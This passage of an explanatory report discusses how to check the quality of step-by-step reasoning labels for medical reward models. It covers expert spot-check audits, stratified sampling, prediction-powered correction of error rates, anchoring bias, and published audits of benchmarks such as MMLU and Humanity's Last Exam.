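Sandwiching is least likely to work when the annotator and the model lack the same knowledge. If textbooks give a misleading impression of how a field is practiced, both may pick it up. An annotator who asked the model to check that impression would then get a confident but wrong confirmation.

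This is a hypothesis, since none of these experiments compared textbook-trained annotators' errors with a model's. The script concordance results give it some indirect support, because models treated new facts as decisive more often than practising doctors did.

If it is true, agreement between student and model would be misleading in the cases that matter most. Suppose that the student is right with probability a and the model with probability b, and that within each kind of step their errors are independent. When they agree on whether a step is sound, the probability that they are right is:

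ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With the accuracies from the earlier voting example, when they agree they are right 94% of the time on ordinary steps (where each alone is right 80% of the time) but only 16% of the time on misleading ones (where each alone is right 30% of the time). The student can't tell the two kinds of step apart, so agreement would reassure them equally on both.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by having medical students, practising physicians and a model label the same steps. A separate group of physicians would have to set the reference labels. If the hypothesis is right, the students' errors should match the model's more often than the physicians' errors do, especially on steps that depend on hedges or omissions.

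Asking students to record their own label before they see the model's opinion would be a sensible precaution. It would protect the labels they get right on their own, though it couldn't correct a misreading they started with. Shi and colleagues suggest testing something similar.

### Whether models now have the missing expertise

The hypothesis may underestimate current models, which may have learned many domain conventions from case reports and clinicians' discussions of their work. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues found that a model could match or outperform physicians. If a model reasons better than practising physicians, it might be able to teach students what they would otherwise have to learn on the wards.

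This is the best reason to doubt that secondhand annotators will remain a problem. But the model in that study was solving cases, and being good at that doesn't guarantee being good at judging someone else's reasoning, which is an annotator's job. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

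A model could also diagnose better than physicians but judge individual reasoning steps by a different standard. For example, it might reject a condensed argument that every radiologist would accept. Med-PRM had good exam results but accepted fewer than half of the sound steps in one test, though that test may not have suited it.

Even if a model's step labels were excellent, a student who consulted them might label steps less accurately than the model alone. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who consulted the model did worse than the model alone. If a model labelled steps better than practising physicians do, a project would probably do best to use its labels directly, without the student. To find out whether the model is better, the project would first need practising physicians to label some of the same steps without seeing the model's labels.

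## Checking secondhand labels with a small expert sample

If practising physicians label a few hundred steps, a project can also use their work to check everyone else's. In a spot-check audit, an expert relabels a sample of the cheaper labels and the team studies the differences. Some teams only want to know what share of their labels is wrong, while others want to repair the dataset or learn which kinds of step are mislabelled so that they can change the guidelines. A sample big enough to estimate the error rate may be too small to show where the errors are.

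Suppose medical students have labelled 10,000 steps and about 5% of the labels are wrong. An expert who checks 400 steps at random can usually estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to decide whether the labels are usable. But the expert can correct only the 20 or so wrong labels in the sample, which leaves about 480 in the dataset.

### How many checks it takes to find an error

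If one kind of error affects a share p of all steps, the chance that n random checks will find it is:

probability of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 steps depend on a radiologist's hedge, and the students misread the hedge in half of those steps. The misreading affects 1% of all steps, so the expert needs to check 299 random steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

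A single misread hedge looks like a slip, so an expert would probably want three examples before suspecting a pattern. However, 299 checks give only a 58% chance of finding three. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 630 checks.

By the same formula, an error rate of up to about 1.5% is still plausible if 200 random checks find no errors. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but one misread report can lead to errors on several steps in a solution. Checking 400 steps from 50 solutions therefore gives the team less information than checking 400 steps from 400 solutions.

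### Sampling by type of step

The team could find this misreading much faster by searching the records for hedges first. The students misread half of the hedged steps, so checking five of them would give a 97% chance of finding at least one misread step.

Sampling this way costs very little precision. Suppose the students are wrong on 4% of the other steps, and the expert spends 100 of the 400 checks on hedged steps and 300 on the rest. The margin on the overall error rate grows only from 2.1 to 2.2 points, while the number of hedged steps the expert sees rises from about eight to 100. The team then has to weight each type by how common it is:

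overall error rate = sum of (type's share of all steps × error rate for that type)

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of that collection of practice exams, used this method. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of the checked questions had errors, but weighting the subjects by size lowered the estimate for the whole collection to 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors. A simple random sample of 400 questions from the whole collection would have included about seven from a subject of average size, too few to measure its error rate. Many of the virology errors were wrong answers to easy questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect that somebody copied them incorrectly from a textbook's website or files.

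Step labels can have the same problem. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had an AI model label 109,664 steps written by a system that searches documents to answer questions. The researchers checked 50 solutions by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. They then had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel a stratified sample of 500. Kappa between the two models' labels was 0.61 overall and 0.82 on steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 on steps of pure reasoning.

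Those reasoning steps made up 0.5% of the labelled data, so a simple random sample of 500 would have included two or three, but the audit included about 50. Kim and colleagues say that judging whether a thought adds anything useful is subjective, and that the other labels matter more for their PRM. That is a fair defence for a search system, where reasoning steps are rare, but most of what annotators label on a hospital record would be reasoning.

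Sampling by type works only if somebody guesses the right types. For clinical text, the research on expertise suggests starting with hedges, findings the writer left unstated, and general rules applied to an unusual patient. A team should still check some steps at random, in case the students have a misconception nobody thought of.

### Errors on which everyone agrees

Many projects send experts only the items on which cheaper annotators disagree. This finds random errors efficiently, because two annotators rarely make one on the same step, but it misses the errors they share.

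In the earlier voting example, each student was right on 80% of ordinary steps and 30% of misleading ones. If two such students independently label 900 ordinary steps and 100 misleading ones, they will disagree on about 330. An expert who resolves all 330 correctly will still leave about 85 errors, and 49 of those will be on misleading steps, which are only a tenth of the data.

In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label the steps in other models' reasoning about audio clips. People relabelled the solutions on which the two models disagreed, apart from some that the team discarded as poor. The team did well to check some cases of agreement too. Two reviewers independently checked a random sample of 200 solutions on which the models agreed on every step. The reviewers agreed on the location of errors more than 95% of the time and on their type more than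 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues concluded that agreement between the models was a reliable sign of good labels.

The published figures don't support that conclusion. They measure how often the reviewers agreed with each other, and two reviewers could agree perfectly that the models were wrong. The audit needed to report how often the reviewers agreed with the models.

The reviewers were members of the research team who had experience evaluating audio models, and they saw the correct answer to each question. This may do little harm when the task is to hear whether a dog barks. It would matter more in radiology, where a research team may have no radiologist and seeing the correct diagnosis can make a bad argument for it seem valid.

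### Correcting an estimate with a few expert labels

Even when an audit can't repair the labels, a team can use it to correct the statistics they compute from them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. The paper is about predictions from machine-learning systems, but the arithmetic also works for labels from students.

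Write 1 for a step labelled wrong and 0 for a step labelled sound. The corrected estimate is:

corrected rate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − expert label) in the audit

Suppose students mark 8% of 10,000 steps as wrong. An expert audits 400 of the steps, chosen at random, and finds that the students wrongly passed 4% of the 400 and wrongly flagged 1%. Each wrongly passed step gives a difference of −1 and each wrongly flagged step a difference of +1, so the average difference is −0.03. Subtracting this difference from the students' 0.08 gives a corrected rate of 0.11, or 11%.

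The 95% margin depends on how much the differences vary in the audit (of n steps) and how much the cheap labels vary in the full set (of N steps):

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the cheap labels / N)

The variance of the differences is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491, and the variance of the secondhand labels is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0491/400 + 0.0736/10,000), which is about 2.2 points.

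| Labels used | Estimated share of wrong steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Students' 10,000 labels | 8% | 0.5 points |
| Expert's 400 labels | 11% | 3.1 points |
| Both | 11% | 2.2 points |

The students' labels alone give the most precise estimate, but it is wrong. Without the students' labels, the expert would have to label about 750 steps to reach a margin of 2.2 points.

The same audit shows why accuracy is a poor summary of step labels. The students labeled 95% of steps correctly, but if they flagged 8% of the audited steps, as they did in the full set, the sample contained 44 wrong steps and they missed 16.

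The method makes no assumption about how accurate the students' labels are. If the students marked every step correct, their labels would contribute nothing, and the margin of error would be the same as for the expert alone. But the audited steps have to be a random sample of the data. If the team samples by type, it has to make the correction within each type and weight the results. The team also shouldn't audit steps it used to train the students, because they would do unusually well on those.

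Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the expert's labels as correct, so the formula can't detect an expert's mistakes. It also corrects only the average, so the team learns that about 11% of steps are wrong but not which ones.

### Repairing the labels

A team can repair labels efficiently by using the audit to find a type of step that is often mislabelled, then having an expert relabel every step of that type. In the hedging example, relabelling all 200 hedged steps would fix 100 errors, while relabelling 200 random steps would fix about ten.

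A project can also pay experts to review everything, as MedPRMBench nearly did with its second physicians. For example, law students marked 41 kinds of clause in CUAD, a dataset of 510 commercial contracts that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, and attorneys reviewed the results. The dataset has more than 13,000 labels.

The law students had studied contracts but mostly hadn't practised law, so CUAD comes close to pairing secondhand annotators with practising experts. The attorneys reviewed the marked clauses one kind at a time, which makes it easier to notice one that doesn't fit. Because this review couldn't reveal clauses the students had missed, the team also ran contract-review software, and attorneys and students checked the clauses it found that nobody had marked. They repeated this until nearly all of the software's new suggestions were wrong. They could still have missed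 a clause that both the students and the software overlooked.

CUAD's review improved the labels, but it was not designed to measure how far law students fall short of attorneys. To measure that, a project has to keep the students' original labels and count the attorneys' changes.

### What counts as an error in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert-written material needs auditing too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists to test AI models. Later that year, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the biology and chemistry answers using human review and an AI search of published papers. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did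 not have to check the answer fully.

The organisers replied with two audits of 200 questions each. They estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate for those three subjects rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted against a question. The margin of error for 200 questions is five or six points at these rates, so 25% and 29% may not really differ. Much of the dispute could be about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

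*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. The team accepted 668 unchanged and another 1,143 after revision, some of which had faults only in the worked solution. They could not decide on the remaining 689, so they released those with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it.

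Their results suggest that checking answers is a poor substitute for checking steps. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 58.6% had a valid answer, but 66.4% had an invalid worked solution. An audit of answers alone would have passed many questions with faulty reasoning.

Zhai and colleagues revised the wording or answers of some questions and retested seven models on them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many good answers had been marked wrong because the reference labels were faulty. But the reviewers had seen models' answers while deciding what to change, so some revisions may have favoured those answers. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

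### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor who sees the existing label may be drawn towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A busy physician who sees that a student labeled a step "sound" has a reason to read it quickly.

Anchoring can bias an estimate that looks precise. Suppose the expert in the worked case sees the students' labels and misses half of the steps they wrongly passed. The audit then finds 2% wrongly passed and 1% wrongly flagged, so the corrected rate is 9% with a margin of 1.8 points, a range that excludes the true rate of 11%.

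In the skin disease dataset SkinCon, a dermatologist who reviewed existing labels disagreed with a smaller share of them than did two dermatologists who labelled images from scratch. Anchoring on the existing labels may be one reason, though the two checks also covered different concepts.

In blind relabelling, the expert labels each step without seeing the student's label or the PRM's score. The sample should mix steps that students passed with steps they flagged, because an expert who receives only flagged steps will expect to find errors. After she commits to a label, the team can show her the student's label and reason so that she can correct any slip. The team should keep both versions, using the blind labels to measure anchoring and the final ones to repair the data.

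Experts also make mistakes without any prompting, and those mistakes matter most when the labels are mostly correct. If 5% of labels are wrong and the expert catches them all but also marks 3% of the correct ones as wrong, the measured error rate will be nearly 8%.

In a double audit, two experts independently label some of the same steps, which helps to show how much of a measured error rate is disagreement between experts. Suppose students differ from one radiologist on 8% of steps, and a second radiologist differs from her on 6%. Most of the students' apparent errors could then be ordinary differences of opinion. If both radiologists reject the same student label, there is much stronger evidence that the label is wrong. A third radiologist can resolve disputes, but some steps may have no settled answer, and marking those as uncertain is better than forcing a decision.

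Two experts from the wrong specialty could still agree on a wrong label. A heart surgeon who audits radiology steps is also a secondhand annotator and may share the students' misreadings. Even the right specialist can overlook an assumption that colleagues share. Gema and colleagues note that MMLU's professional law questions assume American law without saying so. An American lawyer might see no problem with a question that a British lawyer would call unanswerable.

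Readers often can't judge these risks from a published paper. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers. The papers often left out how annotators were trained, how disputes were settled and how well annotators agreed. The researchers' own chance-corrected agreement was only 0.585 on the papers they coded by hand.

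### Teaching an automated judge instead

Scarce experts could spend their time explaining their judgements rather than checking labels. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a Forum AI white paper by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), senior experts reviewed AI-written news answers and explained what they noticed and why it mattered. Staff experts turned recurring patterns into written standards with examples, and other specialists used them to label a reference set. The team then adjusted an automated judge until its labels matched the specialists' as closely as possible, and tested the judge on answers they had set aside.

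Two specialists who had not helped write the standards agreed well on what type of source an answer cited (0.83 on a chance-corrected scale) and fairly well on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). On the same tasks, the judge scored 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that accounts for both missed labels and wrongly added ones.

The team also asked two AI coding agents to design their own judges from a brief description of the task. The judge built with experts reached a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' judges. This gap doesn't prove that the experts' reasoning made the difference, because the experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents' judges were given neither those definitions nor any labelled examples. A fairer comparison would give every judge the definitions and only one of them the experts' explanations.

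News sources are also an easier subject than clinical reasoning, because a short list of categories covers most of them. For step labels, radiologists would have to explain how to tell a routine hedge from a warning. Asking them about real reports should reveal more than asking for general rules, but the judge will still learn only what the radiologists can put into words or show in their labels. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have set different standards, and that settling every dispute with a single label hides real ambiguity.

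The approach needs a lot of expert time at the start. Forum AI spent several hundred hours on interviews across its subjects, whereas a radiologist who takes three minutes per step could audit 400 steps in 20 hours. A small project should probably begin with the audit, and build a judge only if the audit finds errors that experts can explain. Practising experts who had no part in building the judge would then need to audit it blind.
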